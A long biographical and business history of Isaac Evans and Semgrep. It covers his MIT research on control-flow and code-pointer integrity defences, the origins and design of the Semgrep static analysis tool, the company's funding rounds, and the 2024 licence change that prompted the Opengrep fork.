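# Isaac Evans: career of the co-founder and chief executive of Semgrep

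## MIT and research on software defences, to 2015

Isaac Evans is the chief executive of Semgrep, a software security company in San Francisco that he and two other MIT graduates founded in 2017 under the name r2c. Its main product, also called Semgrep, searches code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. MIT News' *An open-source tool for software security* compared the tool to Grammarly, which marks errors in essays and emails.

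Searching code in this way is a form of static analysis, which examines a program's code for faults without running the program. Testing a program by running it finds only the faults that a particular run triggers. Evans's research at MIT also depended on static analysis, but the purpose was to protect running programs from attack.

A running program keeps its data in memory, at numbered addresses. Most operating systems and web browsers are written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory by hand. A small mistake, such as failing to check the length of a list, can let data from outside overwrite whatever is stored next to it. This memory corruption is dangerous because it can change a program's control flow, the order in which it carries out its instructions. A program often finds the next part of its code to run by looking up an address stored in memory, called a code pointer.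 An attacker who can corrupt memory can change a code pointer and make the program jump wherever the attacker likes. At worst, the attacker takes over a stranger's machine across the internet.

### Education and the Army contract

Evans studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, where he took a bachelor's degree in 2013 and a master's degree in 2015. He submitted his thesis, *Analysis of Defenses Against Code Reuse Attacks on Modern and New Architectures* (2015), in September 2015 for the degree of Master of Engineering, although MIT News lists an SM (Master of Science) and WeAreDevelopers' speaker page, *Isaac Evans*, has "BS/MS". His supervisors were Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, and Howard Shrobe, director of security at MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory.

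Evans was already working with his later co-founders, Drew Dennison and Luke O'Malley, when all three were undergraduates in the same department. In January 2011, during the break MIT sets aside for independent projects, they landed a contract to help Army personnel use apps on Android phones more securely. They had no official company, but gave themselves a name and ran the project like a start-up. Evans acted as chief executive, Dennison as chief technology officer, and O'Malley did the product work. O'Malley told MIT News that they fell into the same roles at r2c.

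Dennison asked Joel Schindall, a professor of product engineering who had mentored him, whether they should turn the Army project into a start-up. Schindall told him to "go make mistakes on someone else's dime for a few years." The three took the advice and joined different employers after graduation.

### How far control-flow integrity can protect a program

The thesis concerns control-flow integrity (CFI), a defence that allows a running program to jump only to places its author intended. A static analysis determines in advance which jumps are legitimate, and checks inside the program then compare each jump with that set as it runs.

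Exact checking is slow. Evans noted that industry typically rejects even a 50 per cent slowdown, so many designers had settled for looser checks, such as checking only that a jump lands at the start of some function. Other researchers had already broken these looser versions, but it was unclear whether the weakness lay in the looser checks or in CFI itself. Evans first asked how much protection CFI could give if speed did not matter. He then asked what a processor could add if it attached hidden labels, or tags, to the data it handled.

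To answer the first question, he imagined an ideal form of CFI. It keeps a perfect record of where every function must return (a "shadow stack"), has unlimited labels for matching jumps to their permitted destinations, and builds its map with the best static analysis available. He and his colleagues tested it on Apache and Nginx, two widely used web servers, and found that an attacker could still take control.

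The defence is weak because its map of legitimate jumps cannot always be exact. An exact map would require working out every address that each code pointer could ever hold, and computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for all programs. Any practical analysis therefore risks leaving out some legitimate jumps or permitting some illegitimate ones. If it leaves out legitimate jumps, the defence will halt a program that is working properly, which no user would tolerate. Designers therefore let the analysis permit too many jumps, and an attacker can use the extra ones.

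Well-designed software makes the surplus larger. The core of Apache contains 172 places where the program looks up its next destination in memory, and 108 of them belong to a system that lets add-on modules register functions for Apache to call later. This makes Apache flexible, but it means a static analyser cannot determine which function will run. The group's tests used 51 of the 172 places. An automatic tool redirected the jump at 34 of these, and at three it could also control the data passed with the jump. An attacker needs only one such place, and Evans regarded the tool's count as a lower bound.

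Evans, Long and colleagues (2015) presented the result in *Control Jujutsu* at a computer security conference in Denver in October 2015, with two proof-of-concept exploits that obeyed the rules of fine-grained CFI. The paper mattered because several groups were then building stricter forms of CFI, after the looser ones had failed, in the belief that greater precision would solve the problem. *Control Jujutsu* gave those groups reason to think that stricter enforcement would not be enough while the static analysis behind it remained imprecise. The paper assumes a strong attacker who knows which software the target runs and already has a memory corruption bug to exploit. The finding therefore concerns what CFI can guarantee and does not show how much CFI would hinder an ordinary intruder.

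### Tags on the RISC-V processor

For the second question, Evans's team worked with RISC-V, an openly published processor design that researchers are free to extend. Their version of the processor tags each genuine return address, which records where a program should resume after finishing a function. If the program tries to return to an address without the tag, the processor stops it. This prevents attackers from forging return addresses, but they may still be able to copy a genuine one and reuse it. A stricter policy prevents this by allowing only one usable copy of each return address at a time.

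The stricter rule conflicted with some standard C functions that save a program's state and restore it later, perhaps more than once, because this requires copying that the rule forbids. The team had to build special versions of these functions with weaker protection. A third policy covered pointers to functions and needed help from the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The policy worked on small programs, but the team could not build Nginx because of bugs in the RISC-V compilers of the time. Evans therefore made only modest claims for the tags, writing that they might one day serve as a basis for more fundamental defences.

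### The dispute over code pointer integrity

Evans's other paper of 2015 started a debate by challenging code pointer integrity (CPI), a defence that uses a protected region of memory to store the addresses a program will jump to. Kuznetsov, Szekeres and colleagues introduced CPI in *Code-Pointer Integrity* (2014). It was attractive because it slowed programs much less than protecting all of their memory, which could make them run up to four times slower. CPI guards only the code pointers, and in its developers' tests it slowed C and C++ programs by 8.4 per cent on average.

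The protected region must be isolated from the rest of memory. Older 32-bit Intel-type processors can do this in hardware, but most of their 64-bit successors and the ARM chips common in phones cannot. On these machines, one form of CPI relied on hiding the region at a random place in a vast range of addresses. An attacker would have to guess the location, most wrong guesses would crash the program, and CPI's designers expected somebody to notice the crashes.

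At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2015, Evans, Fingeret and colleagues reported in *Missing the Point(er)* that they had bypassed this hidden form of CPI on an Nginx server in 6 seconds, causing 13 crashes. They also described a slower attack that would take 98 hours and cause no crashes. The slower attack is more damaging to the reasoning behind CPI, which relies on crashes to reveal an attack.

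The CPI authors answered with a conference poster. Kuznetsov, Szekeres and colleagues, in *Getting The Point(er)*, did not deny that the attack worked. They objected that it worked only against the simplest of their five implementations, a proof of concept, and that CPI as a whole was sound. The poster gave these figures:

| Implementation of CPI | Average slowdown | Crashes an attacker should expect to cause |
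|---|---|---|
| Hardware fence | 8.4% | Not vulnerable to this attack |
| Software fence | 13.8% | Not vulnerable to this attack |
| Hidden region, hashtable | 9.7% | About 51,000 |
| Hidden region, two-level table | 8.9% | About 16,000 |
| Hidden region, linear table (the one attacked) | 8.4% | 16 |

The three hidden versions differ in size. A linear table reserves so much space that it can be hidden in only a few places. A hashtable stores the same information more compactly, and CPI's developers estimated that this leaves about 100,000 possible positions. An attacker guessing at random would try half of them on average.

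Evans's group seems to have published no separate reply, but their original paper had already considered a hashtable version. Evans and colleagues put the expected number of crashes at slightly over 16,000, for a program using twice as much memory as Kuznetsov and colleagues later assumed. The two estimates are not far apart, but the groups disagreed about whether tens of thousands of crashes amount to protection. Kuznetsov and colleagues thought that outside monitoring would catch so many. Evans and colleagues had argued that the number left CPI's guarantees in doubt on any remote system without such monitoring, and noted that an earlier published attack had caused a number of crashes within a factor of ten of their estimate.

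They also disagreed about speed. In tests by Evans and colleagues, the hashtable version slowed most standard test programs by less than 15 per cent, but it slowed one by 131 per cent, and four never produced correct output.

In his thesis that September, Evans granted that a software fence might stop the attack, but argued that CPI's only novelty was its speed. Since his group could bypass the versions behind the published speed figures, he placed the "burden of proof" on the CPI authors to show one that was both fast and secure. He also called the overhead of a software fence unknown, although the poster had put it at 13.8 per cent. If that figure is right, a secure CPI for most 64-bit machines has an overhead about five percentage points above the headline figure. This weakens the case for CPI less than the thesis implies, but more than the poster suggests. The CPI authors' book chapter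 *Code-pointer integrity* (2018) still described the method as preventing all control-flow hijacks that exploit memory corruption.

### Lincoln Laboratory and the Defense Department

Evans did this research partly as a member of Lincoln Laboratory, the affiliation he gave on *Missing the Point(er)*. The office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering funded the research through an Air Force contract.

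He also worked directly for the Defense Department, but much less is public about that job. SecTools Podcast (2020) describes him as a former researcher there "under a SFS program", and WeAreDevelopers used the same wording some years later. Software Engineering Daily's *Semgrep* calls him a former computer scientist at the department. None of these biographies gives dates or names an agency.

SFS stands for "scholarship for service", an arrangement in which the government pays for a student's education in return for a period of work. The abbreviation usually refers to CyberCorps, a federal programme for students of computer security. Its graduates owe a year of government service for each year of funding, according to WPI's *CyberCorps*. But the abbreviation alone does not identify the scheme, because the Defense Department has had its own scholarship-for-service programme, SMART, since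 2006. Belanich, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) reviewed SMART in *Evaluation of SMART Program 2.0*.

An unsigned YesPress profile, *Isaac Evans*, names SMART and says Evans spent three years at the department from 2013, overlapping with his time at Lincoln Laboratory in 2014 and 2015. No first-hand source confirms these dates, and the profile is unreliable elsewhere. It says r2c changed its name in 2020, but MIT News was still using the name r2c in 2022. The dates are compatible with Yuan's *Semgrep*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, which places Evans at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures from August 2016.

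## Founding r2c and building Semgrep, 2016 to 2020

Evans wrote his thesis for specialists, but he and his co-founders, Dennison and O'Malley, wanted to build something for people with less technical knowledge. According to MIT News, the three began exploring opportunities in software security in 2016.

### From Redpoint to incorporation

Evans and Dennison did some of this exploring at Redpoint Ventures as entrepreneurs in residence, a title venture capital firms give to people they host who are deciding what company to start. Yuan, the only source to give months, dates their stay from August 2016 to June 2017. Software Engineering Daily also gives Evans this title, and Dennison lists it in his profile on Wellfound, a recruitment site for start-ups. Redpoint dates its partnership with the company to 2016 and calls that investment the Series A, which cannot be right if the term means the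 round r2c announced in October 2020.

Dennison and O'Malley had both worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, O'Malley for three years. In *Introducing Semgrep and r2c*, Evans (2020) recalled that the three founders had worked on security and developer tools for large companies and governments. Despite massive budgets, he wrote, these organisations were usually a generation or more behind the technology giants in security. Their developers hated the code scanners they had to use and did the minimum that compliance demanded. Facebook and Google could afford to build better tools for themselves, and r2c was meant to supply such tools to everyone else.

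Yuan has O'Malley joining r2c as head of product in December 2017, several months after the Redpoint stay ended.

Evans said in January 2022, in Console's *Interview with Isaac Evans*, that he "always wanted to be the CTO of a startup, not the CEO!" Right after signing the incorporation papers, he and a co-founder talked and decided that the opposite division of roles "made a bit more sense". He did not name the co-founder, but Dennison became chief technology officer. This is compatible with O'Malley's memory of the three falling back into their roles from the Army contract, though in Evans's account he became chief executive by a deliberate decision, against his first preference.

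The name r2c very likely stands for "return to corp". The software review site TrustRadius spells it out that way in the title of an entry, and r2c kept its public code under the account name "returntocorp". The company seems never to have explained the name, and the reason for choosing it is unknown.

### Products before Semgrep

In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Secure Ventures*, O'Malley discussed 17 product variations that preceded Semgrep's current form. Little public information exists about all but a few of them.

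The earliest well-documented product was a platform for researchers. People who invent new static analyses usually try them on a handful of projects, publish the results and never run the tools again. r2c's platform let them test an analysis on an entire ecosystem of code, such as npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It could return results on hundreds of thousands of projects an hour. More than 50 researchers at eight universities were using it by July 2019, according to *Beyond the Paper* (Curry On, 2019), the programme entry for a talk by r2c's head of program analysis. r2c's Cam Tenny also co-wrote *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of security threats in npm, with three other researchers.

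Four months after the talk, r2c turned to individual developers. Evans (2019) announced Bento, a free toolkit for Python and JavaScript, in *Our quest to make world-class security and bugfinding available to all developers*. Bento bundled existing linters (simple programs that flag suspect or untidy code) with checks r2c had written, and ran them on the developer's own machine. It set itself up in about 30 seconds and ignored style issues. Developers could also set aside existing warnings and see only new ones, which made Bento easier to adopt on an old project.

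Evans's reason for the change was that most Python and JavaScript developers had never heard of the tools that find deep flaws in code, or could not afford them. He presented Bento as the product r2c had always intended to build, and the platform as preparation for it. There was some continuity, because r2c had used the platform to scan open-source projects and learn which warnings developers switched off. But the customers had changed from researchers testing analyses to programmers protecting their projects.

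Bento's weakness was that new checks took a lot of work to write. Evans announced that the next ones would cover Flask, a popular framework for building websites in Python. r2c wrote many such checks as plugins for existing linters, Flake8 for Python and ESLint for JavaScript. It published separate Flake8 plugins for Flask and three other libraries on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Each linter represents code in its own way, so an engineer had to learn a new representation for every language. The company needed a quicker way to write checks, and a new employee had built one at Facebook.

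### Coccinelle and sgrep

Yoann Padioleau originally wrote the tool that became Semgrep. His history of it, *Semgrep: a static analysis journey* (2021), begins with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. After a doctorate at Inria, the French computing research institute, he joined a group under Julia Lawall and Gilles Muller that was studying how the kernel changes. Kernel developers readily change functions that other parts of the system rely on, and one change can require edits to thousands of files.

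One such change came when the kernel gained `kzalloc`, a single function that reserves memory and fills it with zeros. Programmers had often called two separate functions to do this, and replacing the old pairs took years. An ordinary text search could not find them reliably, because the two calls might be several lines apart, or one call might itself run over several lines.

The group first tried a formal language for rewriting programs, but most kernel developers could not understand it. Padioleau then saw that the group could borrow the notation these developers already used for patches, in which a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. The group added metavariables, which are placeholders such as `$A` that could stand for any variable, and three dots, which could stand for any code in between. The resulting tool, which the group designed in 2006 and released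 as Coccinelle, could apply one of these "semantic patches" to a whole directory of C files.

Padioleau left the project in 2008 and moved to Facebook, where most of the code was in PHP and almost no tools existed to analyse it. He wrote a program analysis library called pfff, and in 2011 joined a group working on the security of Facebook's code. The group designed safer functions for tasks such as fetching data, but had trouble getting developers to give up the old ones. Padioleau adapted part of Coccinelle to PHP and called the result sgrep, short for "syntactic grep", after the standard text-search command grep. Each sgrep pattern carried a message telling the developer what to use instead. Semgrep's rules still combine a pattern, which specifies the code to report, with a message.

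Facebook looked at commercial analysers too and rejected them as slow and prone to false alarms. They were also hard to extend. When Facebook evaluated Semmle's tools in 2012, Semmle sent a specialist with a doctorate to help. With sgrep, developers who knew nothing about program analysis could add rules for their own teams.

In the October 2020 talk *Detect complex code patterns using semantic grep*, r2c engineer Nagy dated both sgrep and pfff to about 2009 and credited them with enforcing nearly 1,000 rules. Padioleau's own account dates sgrep to after his move to the security group in 2011, so the 2009 date probably applies to pfff. He counted just over 200 rules when he left Facebook in 2014. The number may have grown after that, but his is the only figure from the person who ran the tool.

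### The 2019 hackathon and the new name

r2c approached Padioleau in 2019, when he was working on a personal education project and not looking for a job. "I wasn't hired to build it," he later wrote of Semgrep. He saw what sort of checks his colleagues were struggling to write and wondered whether sgrep could handle them. MIT News has the founders deciding to spend an internal hackathon reviving his old project. Padioleau described it as an idea he explored at the hackathon, with no expectation that it would become the main product.

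The old sgrep worked only on PHP. Padioleau designed one general representation that could hold code from many languages, instead of adapting sgrep separately to Python and then JavaScript. In two weeks he wrote a Python parser, which works out the structure of Python code, and moved the sgrep engine onto the new representation. Any later improvement to the matching would then benefit every language.

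Evans and Padioleau then extended the tool so that a rule could combine several patterns, for instance to report code that matches one pattern unless it also matches another. The engine and the original idea were Padioleau's, and Evans named him as the original author when announcing the product in October 2020.

The tool was renamed Semgrep, for "semantic grep", in April 2020. Padioleau explained that it had begun to match code by meaning as well as by form, so "syntactic" no longer fitted. According to the project's description on PyPI, the name changed because other projects were already using sgrep.

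Yuan puts the open-source release at the end of 2020, which is too late. In October 2020, Evans wrote that r2c had released version 0.4, the first since the project's time at Facebook, "earlier this year". A copy of the project's change log, in OCaml's *package commons*, dates version 0.4.8 to 9 March 2020 and version 0.5.0 to 28 April. New versions followed almost weekly, reaching 0.29.0 on 27 October. Evans's post two days later counted 25 new versions since 0.4, which matches the numbering. r2c therefore released the tool by early March 2020, while it was still called sgrep, and the public could use it under the name Semgrep by the spring.

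Estrada (2020), in *Bento 0.9*, was still announcing new checks for Bento on 19 February, before the company dropped the tool. By 19 May, r2c was describing a paid product built around Semgrep.

### How Semgrep matches code

Text search is a poor way to find dangerous code. r2c's *Semgrep: Stop grepping code* (2020) illustrated this with `make_super_user`, a function that gives a user full powers over a system. A grep search for the name also matches comments and printed messages that don't call the function. If a programmer has imported the function under a shorter name, grep misses the calls that use that name.

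Semgrep avoids these errors by working on the structure of the code. It first parses the source file into a tree, which leaves out comments and line breaks. In this tree, a function call, for example, is a branch that holds the function's name and its arguments. Semgrep parses the pattern with the same parser and looks for places where the pattern's tree matches part of the file's tree. Patterns look like ordinary code, so a programmer who knows the language can write them without learning how the tree is built.

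Some of the flexibility comes from the metavariables and dots of Coccinelle, and some from built-in knowledge of each language:

| Pattern | Code it also finds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `foo(..., 5)` | `foo(1, 2, 3, 4, 5)` | The dots stand for any number of arguments |
| `$X == $X` | `a+b == a+b` | The metavariable must stand for the same thing both times |
| `foo(a=1, b=2)` | `foo(b=2, a=1)` | Python ignores the order of named arguments |
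| `x = 1` | `const x = 1` | JavaScript has several ways to create a variable |

Semgrep can also keep track of constant values. Evans's example for Console was a search for calls to a function `foo` with 1 as the argument. The pattern is `foo(1)`, and the file contains this JavaScript:

```
const x = 1
var y = 2
foo(x)
```

The pattern's tree is a call to `foo` with the number 1 as its argument. The third line is also a call to `foo`, but its argument is the name `x`, so the two trees differ. Semgrep has recorded from the first line that `x` is 1, so it treats the argument as 1 and reports a match. `foo(y)` would not match, because `y` is 2. This technique, constant propagation, existed only in a limited form when the tool was renamed, and r2c improved it later.

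The same search fails if the programmer moves the first line to another file:

```
// settings.js
export const x = 1

// main.js
import { x } from "./settings.js"
foo(x)
```

The program behaves exactly as before. But an engine that analyses one file at a time can tell from `main.js` only that `x` comes from elsewhere. It has no value to compare with the 1 in the pattern, so it reports nothing.

### Many languages, one file at a time

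r2c deliberately limited Semgrep to analysis within a single file. Evans told Console that with a tool like Semgrep you "can go deep or you can go broad". Competitors such as Coverity and Veracode had gone deep, with engines that could work out whether one line of code might affect something 20 files away. Because Semgrep analyses each file independently, it can scan many at the same time and runs much faster.

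r2c put its effort into covering more languages. Semgrep supported four at first and 27 by January 2022, among them formats that many analysers ignore, such as the configuration files for Docker and Terraform, two tools for setting up and running software. Every language needs a parser, and parsers need upkeep as languages change. The usual way to parse Ruby is to install Ruby itself and use its own facilities, so 27 languages could have meant 27 installations, sometimes in several versions.

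Tree-sitter, a community project to which GitHub contributes, removed most of this burden. It takes a description of a language's grammar and generates a small, self-contained parser written in C. r2c wrote code to connect these parsers to its own engine, and shared the maintenance of the grammars with Tree-sitter's other users. Evans called the switch from the Facebook-era parsers "a very difficult undertaking".

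The choice also followed from the founders' view of the purpose of security tools. Evans wrote in 2020 that traditional scanners try to find every bug, whereas the technology giants gave their developers safe functions and flagged any code that bypassed them. Such a check seldom needs to look beyond one file, because if a company has banned a function, any call to it is a fault, wherever its data comes from. Padioleau argued that tools looking for deeper bugs must rely on approximations, which cause false alarms, because "no amount of engineering will solve the halting problem", a limit Evans had also encountered in his thesis.

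This reasoning is persuasive for banned functions but weaker for flaws that depend on how data moves through a program. In many serious attacks on websites, the attacker sends text that the program later passes to its database as a command. In a large program, one file may receive the text and another may hold the database call. Each file can look harmless alone, so a single-file engine will miss the flaw unless a rule forbids that kind of database call altogether.

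The limit can also cause false alarms. Evans suggested a rule to find any code that promotes a user to "super user" without first calling the company's authorisation check. If the check is in a different file, a single-file engine cannot detect it and may flag safe code.

r2c eventually built what it had left out. In April 2022, three months after Evans explained the choice to Console, the change log recorded a command for installing the test version of a separate engine, DeepSemgrep. This engine, later renamed Semgrep Pro, added cross-file analysis, which follows data from one source file into another. The company reserved it for its commercial product, and the free engine continued to work on one file at a time.

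## Funding rounds and the company's renaming, 2020 to 2025

r2c gave the Semgrep engine away, so it needed investors' money while it worked out what customers would pay for. It announced four funding rounds between October 2020 and February 2025, each about twice the size of the one before. An unannounced seed round, the first money a start-up raises, came earlier.

The company did not include a valuation in any of its announcements. The estimates below come from *Semgrep IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge bases them on certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out a company's shares. Dividing the money raised in each round by the valuation gives the fraction of the company that the round's investors bought.

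| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Estimated valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 16 May 2017 (not announced) | $3 million | Undisclosed | $12 million | 25% |
| Series A | 29 October 2020 | $13 million | Redpoint and Sequoia | $54 million | 25% |
| Series B | 7 July 2021 | $27 million | Felicis | $187 million | 15% |
| Series C | 18 April 2023 | $53 million | Lightspeed | $398 million | 13% |
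| Series D | 5 February 2025 | $100 million | Menlo Ventures | $799 million | 13% |

Yuan gives a similar valuation for Series C, $395 million, and describes the Series D figure as undisclosed.

### Seed money and Series A

The venture capital firms Redpoint and Sequoia Capital probably supplied the seed money. Evans and Dennison were still in residence at Redpoint in May 2017, and Sequoia dates its partnership with the company to that year.

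The $13 million Series A came from the same two firms. Evans announced it in the October 2020 post that formally introduced Semgrep, and said the money was for building "a security tool that developers might actually love". As evidence of progress, he cited usage rather than revenue. Semgrep had thousands of followers on GitHub, and its public library held more than 900 rules by r2c and outside contributors. The Docker version had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

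Evans also announced two hosted services, the free Semgrep Community and the paid Semgrep Teams. With either, a company could set its coding standards in one place, apply them to all its projects and see the results in tools it already used, such as GitHub and Slack. Teams added features for large organisations. The scanning engine stayed free, so customers were paying for help managing the scans.

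### Series B and GitLab

Felicis Ventures led the Series B in July 2021, and Redpoint and Sequoia invested again. Semgrep's announcement, *r2c's Series B funding* (2021), also reported that GitLab, a platform where companies store and test their code, was moving its security scanning to Semgrep. In GitLab 14, Semgrep became the default analyser for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, replacing the older tools Bandit and ESLint.

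The arrangement brought Semgrep to developers who had never chosen it, but it was not necessarily a sale, since anyone could build the free engine into a product. The research firm Sacra treats GitLab's scanner as competition because companies on GitLab's most expensive plan get Semgrep's engine at no extra cost. GitLab may also have bought something from Semgrep, since Reuters' *Application security platform Semgrep raises $100 mln in new funding round* (2025) lists it among Semgrep's customers.

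r2c could by then name well-known companies that used the tool, among them Salesforce, Stripe, Netflix and Figma. Outside contributors had helped it go from 8 languages to 17 in eight months. One of them added C#, and Slack was developing support for Hack, a language derived from PHP.

The announcement did not break down how r2c would spend the $27 million. Evans later wrote in his Series C post for Semgrep (2023) that the earlier funding had paid for work on the open-source engine and for two commercial products.

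### From a hosted service to open core

Between the two rounds, in January 2022, Evans told Console that Semgrep "is open source and not open core". An open-core company gives away an open-source base and sells closed additions. Evans meant that the whole engine was available under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the software. r2c's business was the hosted service, by then called Semgrep App, which also had a free tier.

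Some Semgrep App features, such as posting comments on a programmer's proposed change, needed a central server. The app also helped large customers choose rules. A company with thousands of projects could pick from thousands of rules, and developers resent warnings they never agreed to. Semgrep App recorded how often developers fixed what a rule reported and what they thought of the rule, so security teams could see which rules were worth keeping.

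Evans's description was accurate for what r2c sold in January 2022, but anyone who took it as a promise about the future would have been disappointed. r2c had a test version of its cross-file engine ready within three months, so it was probably already building the engine when he spoke. By April 2023 the company was selling that engine as part of Semgrep Code, which made the business open core in the usual sense. Evans called the free edition "open-core" in Semgrep's *Series D announcement* (2025).

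The second paid product, Semgrep Supply Chain, checks the outside libraries that a program depends on. If a researcher publishes a security flaw in one function of a library, a scanner that reads only the list of libraries will warn every company that uses that library, including those whose programs never call the faulty function. Semgrep's staff write a rule for almost every published flaw, and the product raises an alert when the customer's code uses the vulnerable part.

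In the Semgrep post, Evans claimed that this removed up to 98 per cent of false alarms, compared with tools that ignore the customer's code, but he cited no test to support the figure. Yuan reports that a named customer, the ride-hailing company Lyft, had 95 per cent fewer unwanted alerts.

Supply Chain runs on the open-source engine, so customers pay largely for the company to write rules as new flaws appear. Semgrep Code customers also get a more powerful engine.

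Semgrep introduced Semgrep Secrets after its Series C round. The product looks for passwords and access keys left in code. Many organisations have turned off simple searches for words such as "password" because of false alarms. Semgrep Secrets checks how the program uses a value, for example whether the program passes it to a library that connects to a database. It also tries the credentials and alerts the customer only if they work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Code security startup Semgrep reels in $100M from investors* (2025).

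By 2025 the company charged by the number of people contributing code. Yuan lists monthly prices per contributor of $40 for Semgrep Code, $40 for Supply Chain and $20 for Secrets. At list price, a company with 100 programmers would pay $10,000 a month for all three, though larger customers could negotiate. Code and Supply Chain were free for projects with fewer than 10 contributors.

This pricing suits a product that spreads through developers. According to Sacra, a programmer finds the free engine, runs it alone and introduces it to a team, often before the security department considers a purchase. Once the employer is a customer, its bill grows whenever it hires more programmers.

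### Series C and the new name

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $53 million Series C in April 2023, with Felicis, Redpoint and Sequoia also investing. In its press release, Semgrep (2023) said it planned to spend the money on new products, sales and marketing, and expansion abroad. Evans said users wanted "complete security solutions rather than point solutions", which explains why a company known for one scanner was adding others.

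Lightspeed (2023) counted over 30 million scans with Semgrep's free engine in the previous year, and Evans reported that users had written more than 40,000 different rules in the company's online editor. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, was using the engine to scan dependencies. SiliconANGLE's *Semgrep raises $53M to help developers detect vulnerable code* (2023) lists Shopify as a user.

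There is less evidence about sales. Yuan writes that the company's revenue-producing products had grown by 750 per cent from 2022, but gives no starting figure. The paid products were new, so this growth could still have brought in little money.

Evans had also just released the first version of Semgrep Assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to assess whether a finding mattered, for instance by identifying test code. Yuan dates the launch to March 2024, but Evans wrote in a Semgrep post on 18 April 2023 that it had happened two weeks before.

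r2c announced its change of name to Semgrep on the same day as the Series C. The tool had become widely accepted among security teams since 2020, and the company wanted its name to recognise the technology on which its other products now rested. Evans adjusted the company's history to match. In 2020 he had written "We founded r2c to bring world-class security tools to developers", and in 2023 he used the same words with "Semgrep" in place of "r2c".

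Console headed its January 2022 interview "CEO, Semgrep", fifteen months before the company announced the new name. Console was featuring the tool, so it probably used the name its readers would recognise.

Evans may have faced a banking crisis shortly before the round. The title of a 2025 podcast episode, From Start-Up to Grown-Up's *#104 Issac Evans*, mentions that he survived his bank's meltdown, but the episode notes don't name the bank or describe his response. The most likely candidate is Silicon Valley Bank, which served many venture-backed start-ups and failed on 10 March 2023, just over five weeks before the Series C announcement.

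### Series D

Menlo Ventures led the $100 million Series D in February 2025, within two months of a disputed change to Semgrep's licensing. Felicis, Lightspeed, Redpoint, Sequoia and Harpoon Ventures also took part. At least the first four of these had invested before, although SecurityWeek's *Semgrep Raises $100M for AI-Powered Code Security Platform* presented all five as new backers.

Semgrep (2025) said in its press release that it would use the Series D money to hire specialists in AI and program analysis, strengthen its sales team, and make the product known beyond security professionals. Sacra also lists international expansion, which the company had given as a purpose of its Series C but not of its Series D.

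Evans described reaching a wider audience as a deliberate second step. The founders had begun with a product for security engineers and made a slide listing the 20 security teams they most wanted as customers. In Semgrep's Series D post, he wrote that the best teams had adopted the product and that the company now had to make it simpler for teams with less time and expertise.

Menlo Ventures' *Why We Led Semgrep’s Series D Round* (2025) reported more than 75 million project scans a year with the free tool, two and a half times Lightspeed's figure for 2022. Yuan's figure for 2024 is 100 million scans, perhaps higher because it includes the paid products. Both lead investors had a stake in the company's success, but the figures consistently show that use grew quickly.

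The company did not disclose its revenue. It claimed hundreds of customers, and Yuan cites an unverified estimate of about $15 million in revenue for 2024. If that estimate and Forge's valuation are both roughly right, investors valued the company at more than 50 times its annual revenue and were paying mainly for expected growth.

Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo who had also led its investment in the AI company Anthropic, joined Semgrep's board. Mark McLaughlin, a former chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, invested his own money and became a board observer, a role that let him attend meetings but not vote. Garrett Souza, who had worked at the rival security company Snyk, became vice president of sales.

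Menlo Ventures' announcement credits the three founders with security expertise "from the NSA and Palantir", without saying who worked where. Dennison and O'Malley had both been at Palantir, and the NSA (National Security Agency) is part of the Defense Department, so Evans may have worked for the NSA during his time at the department.

### Adding up the rounds

After Series C, the company reported total funding of $93 million, which was the sum of Series A, B and C and left out the seed round. After Series D, it reported $204 million, $11 million more than the $193 million from the four announced rounds.

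Forge's figures account for about $4 million of the difference. They include a $3 million seed round, and their more exact amounts for Series A and B total about $1.1 million more than the rounded sums r2c announced. This brings the total to $197.1 million and leaves nearly $7 million unexplained. The company called Harpoon an existing investor in 2025 but had not named it in earlier funding announcements, so Harpoon must have invested without an announcement. The amount and date are unknown.

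The company does not seem to have raised another round since. Sacra still put its total funding at $204 million in 2026, and Yuan's profile, updated that October, lists it as a Series D company.

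## Licence change, AI products and leadership, December 2024 to 2026

Semgrep's free engine helped the tool spread, but competing security companies could also put the engine and its rules into their own paid products, and several apparently did. In December 2024, about eight weeks before it announced its Series D, Semgrep changed its terms to stop some of this.

### The new terms

O'Malley announced the changes on 13 December, and they took effect that day. Semgrep (2024) gave the free engine and rules a joint name, Semgrep Community Edition, which had won 74 per cent of the votes in a survey of users. It also moved the border between the free and paid products:

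| Part of the free edition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Semgrep OSS (open-source software) | Semgrep Community Edition |
| Engine's licence | LGPL 2.1 | LGPL 2.1 |
| Rules' licence | LGPL 2.1 with the Commons Clause | Semgrep Rules License 1.0 |
| Certain fields in exported results | Free to all | Commercial engine, after logging in |
| Remaining experimental features | Free engine | Commercial engine, after logging in |

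The rules were already not strictly open source, because the Commons Clause forbids selling them. The new licence is more restrictive, allowing a company to use the rules internally but not in a competing product or a hosted service. It covers rules that outsiders had contributed as well as Semgrep's own. Vendors had until 31 January 2025 to remove the rules from their products.

The loss of the export fields also affected companies that built on the engine. A scanner may run every time a programmer changes the code, so their products must recognise warnings they have already shown. The free engine used to help with this by supplying a "fingerprint", an identifier for each finding. From version 1.100.0, Semgrep provided such fields only to users who logged in. The company regarded them as internal fields that it had never promised to keep stable.

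### The Opengrep dispute

On 23 January 2025, about ten security companies launched Opengrep, a fork of Semgrep (a separate project that starts from a copy of the code). Aikido Security initiated the fork, and the other backers included Endor Labs, Jit and Orca Security. In *Launching Opengrep*, Aikido co-founder Delbare called the fork a stand by direct competitors to keep a good open-source project alive.

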